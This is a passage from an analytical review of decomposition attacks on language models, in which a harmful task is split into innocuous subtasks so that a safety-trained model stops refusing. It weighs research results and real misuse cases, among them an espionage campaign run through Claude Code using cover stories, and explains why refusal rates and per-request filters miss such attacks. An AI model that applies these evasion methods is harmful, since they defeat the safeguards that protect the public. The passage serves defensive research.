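- When gpt-oss-120b passed the entire task to GPT-5.2, the pair solved 41.7 percent.
- When gpt-oss-120b split the task according to a fixed plan, the pair solved 27.8 percent.
- When gpt-oss-120b chose each subtask after seeing the previous answer, the pair solved 63.9 percent.

An attacker could therefore have got much of this help by asking for it directly. The experiment shows that a weak supervisor can recover a stronger model's ability while hiding the overall task from it, but not that splitting the task overcomes refusals. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026) would be a closer test of that, because it restricts its cybersecurity comparison to tasks that the weaker model cannot solve alone and that a strong model can solve but its aligned version refuses.

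The 63.9 percent is striking because the pair outperformed GPT-5.2 alone, with 23 successful runs to 16. Brown and colleagues attribute this to how the supervisor divides the work. They may be right, but none of the five conditions has GPT-5.2 dividing the work for itself. Without that condition, the counterpart of Jones and colleagues' control, one can't tell whether the pairing helped or GPT-5.2 would have done as well by taking the task one step at a time. The fixed plan's poor result does suggest that splitting helps only if the supervisor can change course. With twelve tasks, though, a few lucky runs could shift these percentages considerably.

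The weaker model may also now be capable enough to do the whole task. GLM-5, another open-weight model, solved nine of the ten tasks alone. With GPT-5.2 subagents, it solved nine when the subtasks were disguised and all ten when they were not. In a broader comparison of ten models, *CyberDualEval* (2026) found that the three open-weight models rarely refused and had the highest success rates on unsafe requests, between 59 and 64 percent. For tasks like these, an attacker has little reason to divide the work.

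### Can a perfectly aligned model still enable harm?

Jones and colleagues conclude that a perfectly aligned model can be misused without ever producing a malicious output. If "perfectly aligned" means that a model refuses every malicious request and produces nothing malicious, their code experiment comes close to proving this by example. Claude 3 Opus wrote no vulnerable scripts when asked for them. It wrote only secure programs, but with those programs, Llama 2 70B's success rate at producing vulnerable scripts rose from 3 percent to 43 percent. More refusal training would have made no difference unless Anthropic had taught Opus to refuse ordinary programming questions.

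An aligned model can't always work out what its answers are for. A request for a secure file-upload page, for example, contains no clue that someone intends to add a flaw later. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally in *AI safety is not a model property* that an attacker can withhold the context that would make a request look dangerous, so even a model with excellent judgement would lack the information it needs. A stateful monitor would have more of that information.

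A harder objection is that the strong model may add little to what an attacker can already find online. Programs that handle file uploads, for example, are easy to find. Jones and colleagues compare each pair of models with each model working alone, but not with a weak model editing code that a human wrote and published. If that worked nearly as well, Claude would have saved the attacker little more than some searching. The objection is weaker for unusual or very specific programs, which may not be available online. The experiments show that a well-behaved model can contribute to harm, but to measure how much it adds, researchers would also have to compare it with everything else an attacker could use.

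Jones and colleagues also made only weak attempts at jailbreaking, and they acknowledge that a better jailbreak might get more out of the strong model than splitting the task does. They consider this advantage temporary, because an attacker can still split the task if developers eventually make jailbreaks impractical.

### Testing models one at a time

Before releasing a model, developers usually test whether it will carry out dangerous tasks. Opus would have passed a test on vulnerable code because it refused, and Llama 2 70B would have nearly passed because it wasn't capable enough. Testing them separately would not have revealed the 43 percent success rate they reached together. A more informative test would let testers acting as attackers use the new model alongside the best open-weight ones, and measure the misuse uplift, which is how much more they achieve than with the open-weight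 models alone.

Choosing which open-weight models to include in a test is difficult. Mixtral scored best on vulnerable code when used alone, but Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B both did better when paired with Opus. Llama 2 13B did worse with Opus than Llama 2 7B did, apparently because it refused more often. It returned no script in 84 percent of attempts, compared with 45 percent for the 7B model. An attacker could remove the model's refusals, though Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or motive to do so. A test that uses open models only as released can therefore understate the danger.

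The results also go out of date as new models are released. Suppose Llama 2 13B had been the only open-weight model when Anthropic tested Opus. The pair would have succeeded on 4 percent of the code examples. If Meta had then released the 70B version, the rate would have risen to 43 percent without any change to Opus. This is why Jones and colleagues want developers to keep testing a model for as long as they offer it. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, open-weight models now trail the leading closed ones by less than a year, and the gap has been shrinking, so capable new models to pair with a refusing one should keep appearing.

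A new strong model can also make older open-weight models more dangerous. The 2024 results give only modest support for this, since Llama 2 70B reached 39.0 percent with Haiku and 42.7 percent with the much more capable Opus. The choice of weak model mattered far more on this task than the choice of strong model. An attacker can also train the weak model on the strong model's answers, and afterwards no longer needs the strong model. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's harmless chemistry answers closed about 40 percent of the performance gap on hazardous chemistry tasks.

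However, the release of a capable open-weight model can increase the total danger while reducing how much an older strong model contributes to it. For an attacker who has only gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.2 raised the success rate on the ten Cybench tasks from zero to about 40 percent. For an attacker who has GLM-5, it added at most ten percentage points. Developers therefore need to track both what a pair of models can do and how much of that depends on their own model. If they look only at the pair, they may impose restrictions that hardly hinder attackers.

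Once their own models are in use, providers can't inspect the weak model's outputs. Jones and colleagues suggest that defenders could look for harmful material where it appears, for example by having the code-hosting site GitHub scan new code for vulnerabilities. This would be expensive and need many organisations to cooperate. It would also miss a malicious script that the attacker runs without uploading it anywhere.

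## How much does splitting the task help on questions that models refuse?

To measure how much splitting a task helps an attacker get past refusals, researchers need questions that a strong model refuses and a weak unrestricted model can't answer. Older tests didn't meet both conditions. HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, was too easy. Brown and colleagues tested a range of models on its chemical, biological and cybercrime requests with a simple jailbreak, and most scored above 80 percent. WMDP, the set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge that Glukhov and colleagues used in their 2024 experiments, was hard enough for some purposes, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9 percent of it without refusing. Later strong models also don't refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues published.

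### Fifty biology questions

Brown and colleagues built their own test, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, which they presented in 2025 and revised in April 2026. They had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones on the same topics. Each new question then had to meet three criteria:

- Strong models can answer it. DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all had to choose the same option, which left 4,042 of 4,800 candidates.
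- Models with safety training refuse it. The researchers used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet for this check, and 1,227 questions remained.
- Weak models fail it. Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B had to be wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50.

An appendix gives a different count, in which GPT-4.1 wrote 7,500 candidates in three rounds, 57 survived, and the researchers dropped the seven that most resembled others. By either count, about one candidate in a hundred survived.

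Brown and colleagues define misuse uplift on a set of tasks T as r_attack(T) − r_weak(T), the success rate with the strong model's help minus the weak model's success rate when asked directly.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B split each question and later combined the answers. Brown and colleagues let the attacker call the strong model up to twelve times per question and gave four jailbreak methods the same limit. They also tested an improved attack, after training Qwen2.5-7B on 700 examples of o3-mini splitting harmless exam questions. The training seems to have improved its subquestions rather than its knowledge of biology, because it scored about the same as before when it had to answer the subquestions itself.

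These are the percentages of correct answers, with the best of the four jailbreaks for each model:

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition | Decomposition, trained splitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
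| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

Decomposition raised GPT-5's score to 50.6 percent, although the model refused nearly everything when asked directly and jailbreaks helped little. Brown and colleagues chose questions that the two Claude models refused, so those models were bound to score low in the first column. The selection does not explain GPT-5's refusals, because its responses were not used to choose the questions.

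For most of the other models, splitting had no clear advantage over a jailbreak, which did better on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, and about as well on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This makes sense if the attacker's main obstacle is refusal. When a jailbreak works, the strong model answers the whole question, which is better for accuracy than having a weak model combine twelve partial answers. Jailbreak prompts are easier to detect, though, which matters to an attacker who wants to keep an account. Splitting helps mainly against models that are hard to jailbreak, as Jones and colleagues had expected.

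Brown and colleagues also varied the number of pieces, with Mixtral-8x22B as the weak model and GPT-4.1 as the strong one. On the refused questions, accuracy rose with the number of pieces. On WMDP, where the strong model answered directly, splitting made the results worse. This counts against the idea that decomposition works merely by using more computation on each question. It also fits the Cybench result in which a fixed plan of subtasks did worse than giving GPT-5.2 the whole task. An attacker therefore benefits from splitting only when it avoids a refusal.

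The gains were smaller on a set of 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because models refused fewer of those in the first place.

### How much of the score is uplift?

The uplift from GPT-5 is about 20 to 25 points, less than the 49-point gain in its row. GPT-5 scored 1.3 percent when asked directly only because refusals count as wrong answers, while random guessing scores 25 percent on these four-option questions. Brown and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B alone performs close to chance. It scored between 27.6 and 33.2 percent when it split the questions and answered the pieces itself.

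The same scoring rule makes the jailbreaks look worse than they are. A jailbreak that meets a refusal scores zero, but the weak model in a decomposition attack always picks an option, even if the strong model refused half the subquestions. An attacker whose jailbreak was refused could also guess. If every failed jailbreak on GPT-5 was a refusal, guessing would raise the best jailbreak's score from 18.7 to about 39 percent, which is still below decomposition. For o3, the same calculation raises the score from 56.7 to about 67.5 percent, almost level with decomposition.

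Fifty questions is also a small sample. Brown and colleagues report intervals of about two points either side for most scores, but these describe only how much the results vary when the attack is repeated on the same questions. A different fifty questions could have given a different average. For a score near 50 percent, the standard error from sampling questions can be as large as √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 points, so a 95 percent interval for GPT-5 runs from roughly 37 to 64 percent. The whole interval is still far above the best jailbreak's 18.7 percent. The advantages over jailbreaks of 12 points on o3 and three points on GPT-4o could easily be due to chance.

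The selection of questions raises the measured uplift. Brown and colleagues kept only questions that the weak models got wrong, which set a low baseline by design, and some of those questions will have got in because a weak model was unlucky. The test only works with hard questions, but the last filter removed 96 percent of the questions that Claude had refused, mostly because the weak models answered them correctly too often. An attacker would therefore not have needed a strong model for a typical refused question, and the measured uplift applies only to the hardest few percent.

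The benchmark's answer key may contain errors, because Brown and colleagues treat agreement among three strong models as a proxy for correctness, and their pipeline doesn't include a check by a biologist. If the three models agree on a wrong answer, an attack that leads the weak model to the same answer will count as a success. The benchmark does seem to test real knowledge of biology, since ten models' scores on it correlated at 0.94 with their general strength on biology tests. The correlation for WMDP's biology questions was 0.11. This makes widespread errors in the key less likely, but the other models could share those errors too.

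What matters most is which weak model the attacker has. In a supplementary experiment, Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with larger open-weight models and used six subquestions per question:

| Open-weight model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 73 | 85 |

Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family, scored 68 percent without help, which is more than Qwen2.5-7B scored with help from GPT-5. GPT-5's help added ten points to Qwen2.5-72B's score and nothing to Qwen3-235B's. Qwen3 had a slight advantage because it was one of the models whose agreement determined the answer key. Llama gained far more, but Brown and colleagues attribute its low score without help partly to refusals, which an attacker could remove.

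So an uplift of 20 points or more applies to an attacker limited to a small model. Brown and colleagues argue that this case matters because a weak model can stand in, imperfectly, for a person with little expertise, and testing one is much cheaper than recruiting volunteers. They add that a provider's fast hardware and built-in tools could help even an attacker whose own model is just as good as the provider's. Still, anyone who can rent enough computing power to run Qwen3-235B would have gained nothing from GPT-5 on these questions.

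### Tasks with a working result

Multiple-choice questions give the weak model four candidate answers, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Sun and colleagues avoided this by using programming tasks, where software tests can check whether the final product works. They wrote 500 synthetic tasks with unauthorised aims, used nine for development, and tested the remaining 491 against the three conditions described earlier.

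Two commercial models refused all 491 tasks when given the whole request. The attacker's own model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with its refusals removed, split each task into one request per required function. The protected service received each request once, without rewording. For 262 tasks (53 percent), every returned function and the assembled program passed their tests.

Chance can't produce a working program, so this is clearer evidence than the biology scores that splitting turns refused tasks into completed ones. It is weaker evidence of how dangerous the result is, because the tasks are synthetic and ran only in a sealed test environment. The local model also attempted each task only as a whole. It might have completed some of the 262 by writing the functions one by one itself, a control that Jones and colleagues included in their experiments.

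### Does a better model make the attack more dangerous?

A more capable model should give better answers to harmless questions, and better answers should be more useful when combined. Liao and colleagues try to make this argument precise with a theorem about training.

They compare a deployed model with an ideal one. The ideal model answers each permitted question exactly as the training data would imply, given unlimited data and capacity. Suppose an attacker asks k questions in separate sessions and feeds the answers to a composer. Let R be the probability that the composed result is forbidden when the deployed model answers, and R* the same probability when the ideal model answers. Let Δ be the deployed model's excess loss, meaning how much worse it predicts the ideal answers than the ideal model would. If the questions all come from the same distribution, then

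|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2).

The proof takes four steps:

1. The excess loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the ideal answers and the deployed model's answers.
2. The model answers each question independently, so the divergences for k answers add up to kΔ.
3. Combining the answers cannot increase the divergence, because processing data never makes two distributions easier to tell apart.
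4. Pinsker's inequality converts a divergence of kΔ into a limit of √(kΔ/2) on how much the probability of any event can differ, including the event that the result is forbidden.

For example, with five questions, an R* of 0.30 and a Δ of 0.01, the square root is about 0.16, so the real model's risk lies between 0.14 and 0.46. As training improves and Δ shrinks, the risk has to approach 0.30.

Liao and colleagues say that this doesn't prove that risk rises with scale. The theorem limits how far R can be from R*, but not whether R is above or below it. If a poor model's answers produced forbidden results more often than the ideal model's would, improving the poor model would lower the risk. If the training data don't contain the ingredients of a forbidden result, R* is near zero, and R approaches zero too as the model improves.

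The bound can also easily become useless. Once kΔ reaches 2, it allows a gap of 1, and two probabilities can never differ by more than that. Δ applies to a complete answer, so small errors on each token (a word or part of one) add up. If an answer is 60 tokens long and the excess loss is only 0.01 per token, Δ is 0.6, and with five questions the bound allows a gap of 1.22. With five questions and an R* of 0.30, the bound guarantees a risk above zero only if Δ is below 0.036 for the entire answer. Asking more questions loosens the bound further, though an attacker would normally ask more questions to increase the chance of success.

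The theorem is also hard to apply to commercial models because its ideal model reproduces the training data, while safety training deliberately moves a model away from that data. A model that leaves out details its training data would supply has a higher excess loss on those questions, however capable it is. Liao and colleagues assume that excess loss falls, or at least doesn't rise, as models grow. This assumption is reasonable for models that have only been pretrained, but much less certain for the versions that companies release.

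### Recovering a text from scattered facts

Liao and colleagues tested the mechanism on harmless material. They took 100 instructions from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles, and had a language model break each into separate facts. They added the facts to a training corpus but left out the original instructions. On this corpus they trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. The transformers had widths from 32 to 512, and the researchers measured how much probability each one assigned to the original instructions.

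Wider models assigned the target instructions a higher probability. This proves little by itself, because wider models predict all kinds of text better. The researchers therefore added a comparison, and the target instructions' advantage over it grew with width. The paper describes this comparison in two ways, which support different conclusions. In the appendix, the comparison model trains on facts from a different set of instructions and then predicts the same target texts, so any difference would come from having seen the relevant facts. In the main text, the comparison is a second set of instructions whose facts were also in the corpus, so the targets may simply have been easier to predict.

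Even on the more favourable reading, the networks had three layers, and the measure was the probability they assigned to a text. A model can assign a text a higher probability and still be unable to produce it.

### Larger and smaller models answering the same questions

The experiment with 600 harmful aims, described earlier, is closer to real use. Only the model answering the subquestions changed. The aims covered twelve domains, from phishing to bioterrorism, with 50 in each. Four language models judged which of two combined answers would help more with the original aim. A model won a comparison if at least three judges preferred its version.

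Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models usually beat the smallest one. GPT-5.2 did well against all of them despite its many partial refusals, because these often contained usable information. DeepSeek-Chat refused outright 11 percent of the time, the highest share of any model, and lost more often than its general ability would suggest. Refusing the individual questions can therefore reduce the harm, provided the refusals don't include usable information.

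The judges often disagreed. When they compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, all four chose the same winner for only 20.5 percent of the aims, and a standard measure of agreement beyond chance was 0.066, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is too little agreement to rank the two models, though the judges agreed more on most other pairs.

Liao and colleagues also had judges rate each combined answer separately, from 0 to 1. The average rating rises with model size within each family, from 0.845 for Qwen3-0.6B to 0.961 for Qwen3-32B, and from 0.915 for Gemma3-1B to 0.955 for Gemma3-27B. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.980. Depending on the judge, 69 to 90 percent of the ratings were a perfect 1, which left little room for better models to score higher. It's hard to believe that a model as small as Qwen3-0.6B supplied most of what someone would need to carry out 600 harmful projects. Probably the judges gave high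 ratings to answers that sounded specific, or the composing model added its own knowledge despite instructions not to.

The study has no baseline in which the composing model works alone, or in which the researchers ask each model directly to do the harmful task. Without these baselines, the results can suggest that larger models contribute more to this attack than smaller models in the same family, but they don't measure how much the attack increases someone's ability to cause harm.

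### Results on models from 2026

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight GLM-5.3. The models worked as agents in a simulated company with databases, file storage and a messaging system. The 253 tasks included stealing data, falsifying audit records and tampering with invoices. Another model, GPT-4o, split each task into an average of six subtasks. The agent started each subtask with an empty conversation, but its earlier changes to files and database entries remained.

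Unlike in the attacks above, the agent produces the harmful result in the company's own systems as it works, so nobody combines the answers elsewhere. Some subtasks also have the agent act on material that an earlier subtask stored, without naming that material, which makes the method more like payload splitting.

Given the tasks whole, six of the seven agents refused 88.3 to 96.4 percent of them and completed at most 2.8 percent. When the tasks were split, these agents refused at least one subtask in 5.5 to 16.6 percent of cases and completed 42.7 to 68.3 percent. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused fewer of the whole tasks, and splitting them raised its success rate from 15.7 to 32.0 percent. Programs checked most of the results by inspecting the systems afterwards.

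In this test, the most capable models didn't complete the most split tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer than the older and smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues read through the agents' work and attribute this to overthinking. They ran the larger models only once each, so the order might change on a second run. Safety training doesn't seem to explain the order, since refusals accounted for at most 32.1 percent of the failures on split tasks across the seven agents, and the rest were mistakes in carrying out the work.

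These figures overstate what a closed model adds for an attacker with good open-weight alternatives. The study's weak model, Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed, attempted only the whole tasks and completed none. GLM-5.3, which is open-weight, was one of the six agents that completed at least 42.7 percent of the split tasks. The study didn't test GLM-5.3 on the whole tasks with its refusals removed, so there is no baseline for calculating how much uplift GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 would give the best-equipped attackers.

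As of October 2026, there appear to be no published decomposition results for models newer than these.

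## Have real attackers split tasks this way?

Anthropic has described hackers, spyware authors and weapons engineers who broke up their work to hide its purpose from Claude. Most of them also lied about who they were or what the work was for, so it's hard to tell how much the splitting helped. Researchers also cite incidents that may involve no deliberate splitting, because people normally ask a chatbot for help one piece at a time. A job applicant, for example, might ask for a cover letter on Monday and interview practice on Thursday. Calling an incident a decomposition attack requires some evidence that the attacker split the task to avoid a refusal or escape notice.

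### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

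The operators chose a target, and their software gave Claude narrow technical tasks, such as scanning a system for weaknesses, testing a password or extracting data. Anthropic says each task looked legitimate by itself. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people mostly approved the next step. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

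The operators also told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences, so the campaign is best described as decomposition combined with a jailbreak. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. That is plausible, because splitting alone can't make many of these tasks look harmless. Trying stolen passwords on a company's database is an intrusion unless the company has agreed to it, however small the request. The cover story made it seem that the companies had agreed. Splitting probably made the story more believable, because an instance of Claude that saw only one task had less evidence that the story was false. Anthropic did not report what happened when the attackers used only one of the two methods, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

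It's also unclear how much of the splitting happened where Anthropic couldn't see it. Brown and colleagues (2026) attribute the splitting to an external orchestrator. Anthropic writes that the attackers' framework used Claude to divide attacks into tasks for other instances of Claude, though the framework also tracked progress and collected results across sessions. If Claude did the splitting, some sessions must have contained much more of the plan than a decomposition attack needs to reveal.

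Other sessions also showed evidence of an attack. In one database theft, Claude logged in with stolen credentials, extracted password data, created a hidden account for later access and sorted what it had taken by intelligence value. Someone reading that session alone could have recognized the theft if they doubted the cover story.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It then spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts as it found them. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second. An attacker who needed only a dozen answers could ask at a human pace and would not stand out this way.

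### Job applications and the Las Vegas explosion

OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes ChatGPT accounts that the company banned for preparing possibly fraudulent applications for remote jobs in IT and software engineering. OpenAI could not determine where the users were. In an earlier, similar case, OpenAI banned dozens of accounts and found posts apparently meant to recruit Americans to support the scheme unknowingly.

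In their 2025 paper, Brown and colleagues present the job applications as a decomposition attack. The users wanted a remote job under a false identity, and they asked separately for things like cover letters and answers to interview questions. The structure fits, because each piece is harmless and the combination is fraud. It is less clear that the users split the task to avoid a refusal. Brown and colleagues mention no sign that they did, and an honest applicant would divide the work the same way. The case probably fails Sun and colleagues' condition that the attacker needs the protected service, because a weak unrestricted model can write a passable cover letter.

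Brown and colleagues argue that OpenAI had to look across many users' requests to recognise the scheme. Defenders face much the same problem whether or not fraudsters split the work to disguise it, but only deliberate disguise shows that attackers are adapting to safeguards.

The Las Vegas case is even weaker evidence. In January 2025, a man detonated a bomb in a vehicle outside a hotel there, in an attack that left one person dead and seven injured. Brown and colleagues quote news reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. They point out that he asked these questions instead of directly asking how to build a bomb.

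But someone with a half-formed plan might also ask these questions as they came to mind. The reports that Brown and colleagues quote don't indicate that ChatGPT refused a more direct request, or that he avoided making one because he expected a refusal. A search engine could probably have answered all three questions. They became public only after the explosion, and the quoted reports don't suggest that a safeguard had flagged them. The case shows that a dangerous person's questions can look ordinary, but it doesn't show that he disguised them.

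### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) offers clearer evidence, from operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Iranian attacker used free Claude accounts, spread over 16 one-person organisations, to build spyware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the attacker's openly malicious requests. The attacker also divided projects into web-development requests that each looked harmless, and Anthropic admits that its safeguards worked less consistently when the work was split across later, smaller sessions.

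Of these cases, this one is the closest to an experiment, because the same attacker made both direct and divided requests. But Anthropic doesn't say how often the divided requests succeeded, so we don't know how much dividing them helped. Some of what Claude built also didn't look harmless on its own. It helped with a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots, which would be hard to present as web development.

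Anthropic also reports that the people behind four weapons projects spread their work over many sessions to conceal its full nature. One group, in northern Yemen, used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid the software's purpose and divided the work so that no single session revealed it. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic discovered the group while investigating suspected weapons development.

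The group's efforts to hide its goals are the better evidence that it split the work deliberately. The number of sessions is weak evidence by itself, because any large software project takes many. These engineers already had hardware and expertise, unlike the novice attackers whom many experiments simulate with a small model.

In other cases, the attacker made little effort to hide. A procurement manager in Russia used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tenders for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic says that this activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane. But the same user also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls, so the mundane requests seem to have been a routine part of the job rather than an attempt to disguise it.

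Attackers also divide work for speed. A Chinese-speaking hacking group had a lead agent split reconnaissance among many subagents working in parallel. Legitimate users of coding agents do this too, so a log full of narrow subtasks doesn't prove that anyone is hiding anything.

Sometimes attackers divide the work among different models. A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to design a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. Models on the agency's computers ran the finished system, which could produce a dossier on any phone number. This resembles Jones and colleagues' pairing of a strong model with a weaker one. Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account stopped the development work but not the system. Claude's share of the work was far from harmless, though, because the consultant also had it remove a warrant requirement from the part that wrote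 the dossiers.

A company in China that ran more than 20 dating apps used models from several providers for separate jobs. Claude played thousands of fake singles, a smaller model suggested replies for paid human workers, and an image model made the pictures. Anthropic says no single exchange with Claude revealed the deception. The company may simply have picked a suitable model for each job, but as a result each provider saw only part of the fraud.

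### Easier ways around a refusal

Many attackers may not need to split tasks. Web searches and unrestricted open-weight models were enough for most tasks in the older safety tests that Brown and colleagues criticised in 2025. Test tasks may be easier than what real attackers want to do, but the threat reports also provide some support for this view. The espionage group relied overwhelmingly on open-source hacking tools, and none of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report depended on a technique that defenders had never seen.

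Claude still did work that would otherwise have required a team, often on many targets at once. An attacker may therefore split a task to get labour from a strong model, even when the necessary knowledge is freely available. Tests that measure only whether a weak model can answer a hard question would miss that benefit.

Other attackers had no need to split their tasks, because whole requests worked with little or no disguise. Someone in Bangladesh who produced fabricated political news through 29 Claude accounts named the program "fake_news_3.py". A police academy student in China was refused, tried a different prompt and received guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for state control.

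Users who do meet firm refusals can switch models. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a platform that resold access to AI models, and the platform's developer built a mechanism that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Another researcher, planning experiments on bird flu, worked with two of Anthropic's weaker models because the classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic doesn't claim that either group of scientists meant harm, but their behaviour suggests that people will often switch models before they go to the trouble of splitting up a project. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) also found that malicious users increasingly appeared to combine several models.

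Switching to a permissive model works only while one is good enough for the job, so attackers will have more reason to split their tasks if the best models become much more capable than the permissive ones.

### How common is it?

No provider appears to have published a count of these attacks. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2026 that distributed misuse had featured prominently in reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but those reports cover only selected cases. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse.

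A larger dataset doesn't settle the question either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classified 13,873 actions by 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The classification used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques that covers what attackers do to their victims' systems but not how they divide up requests to a model. The users of 84.4 percent of the accounts had sought help with "defense evasion", which in this catalogue means evading the victim's security measures, not Claude's safeguards.

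The selection of accounts matters more, because Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose malicious activity they knew in enough detail to classify. A well-designed decomposition attack is meant to keep that detail from the provider. Nobody has the real numbers, but suppose that 200 of every 1,000 malicious users split their tasks, and that a provider catches 5 percent of them and 50 percent of the others. It will catch 10 users who split tasks and 400 who don't. Splitting will then appear in about 2 percent of the cases it knows about, although the true share is 20 percent.

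On the other hand, published cases may overstate how common splitting is among the attackers a provider catches, because a company looking for notable examples is more likely to write about an elaborate scheme than a crude one. Trends are also uncertain. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts posing at least a medium risk rose from 33 to 56 percent between the two halves of their study, but they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

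Several of the attackers described here gave themselves away through signs other than the split tasks: the espionage group worked at an inhuman pace, the spyware author made openly malicious requests, and the procurement manager wrote about evading trade controls. Someone who asked a few well-chosen questions and combined the answers on their own would leave none of these traces. Comparing activity across accounts might reveal some of these people, but a person who used a single account sparingly could still look like any other customer.

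Even when a provider catches someone, it rarely learns how they used the answers. OpenAI said it had seen only a small part of the earlier employment scheme and could not assess its impact without information from others.

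## Why do refusal rates and prompt filters miss it?

Developers commonly test a model for misuse by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. Suppose a model refuses all 100 requests in a test. An attacker then splits each request into five harmless-looking subquestions, and the model answers all 500. The model would keep its perfect score even if the developer added those answers to the test and graded them one at a time, because no single answer is forbidden. The score would change only if someone graded the five answers for each original request together.

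Filters have the same weakness. Checking answers one at a time can rule out forbidden results only if no combination of permitted answers produces one. A filter that strict would have to block a great deal of ordinary chemistry and programming. Liao and colleagues therefore define the forbidden set over combined results rather than individual answers.

### Security adversaries and inferential adversaries

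Glukhov and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attacker. A *security adversary* tries to make the model produce a forbidden output. Attack success rates measure this kind of attacker, scoring an answer to a harmful question q as 1 if it is in the forbidden set T_q and 0 otherwise. An *inferential adversary* tries to learn something forbidden, and succeeds if the answers convey it, even if no single answer is forbidden. This attacker starts with some degree of belief in each possible answer to q, and updates those beliefs after k questions and answers, h = {(q₁, a₁), …, (q_k, a_k)}. The score s(q, h) depends on how much more confident the attacker has become in the forbidden answers.

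An attacker might want the answer to a multiple-choice question with four options, where knowing the correct one would be dangerous. With no other information, the attacker gives each option a 25 percent probability. Three textbook answers on related topics then raise the attacker's confidence in the correct option to 85 percent. Each answer gets a security score of 0, but the inferential score for the whole exchange is well above zero.

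Glukhov and colleagues assume that both sides know what T_q contains, so either can check a security score. The inferential score is harder to check because it depends on what the attacker already believed. A novice might be able to settle the question from the same three answers in which a virologist would find nothing new. This is probably part of why developers report refusal rates, even though the inferential score is closer to what worries them.

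The two definitions differ in what counts as success, so researchers can score a jailbreak by either one, whatever technique it uses. The yes-or-no score can also overstate danger. Brown and colleagues note that jailbroken models often return vague or wrong instructions, which may count as harmful output but wouldn't teach an attacker much.

Sun and colleagues point out that a better classifier would not remove the underlying problem. If an attacker and an engineer send the same text, a stateless filter must treat them alike, so it either refuses the engineer or helps the attacker. Such overlap is easy to find. The tasks in their study required 365 distinct pieces of functionality, and the researchers collected 11,393 benign requests for them, about 31 for each.

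### How well do guard models recognise the pieces?

An attacker's subquestions might still differ from ordinary ones in ways a classifier could detect. Brown and colleagues tested whether Llama Guard 3 could distinguish between subquestions generated from two sources. They labelled subquestions unsafe if they came from the refused questions in their benchmark, and safe if they came from WMDP questions, which strong models almost never refuse. They ran a similar test on jailbreak prompts.

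They measured the classifier's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen unsafe prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

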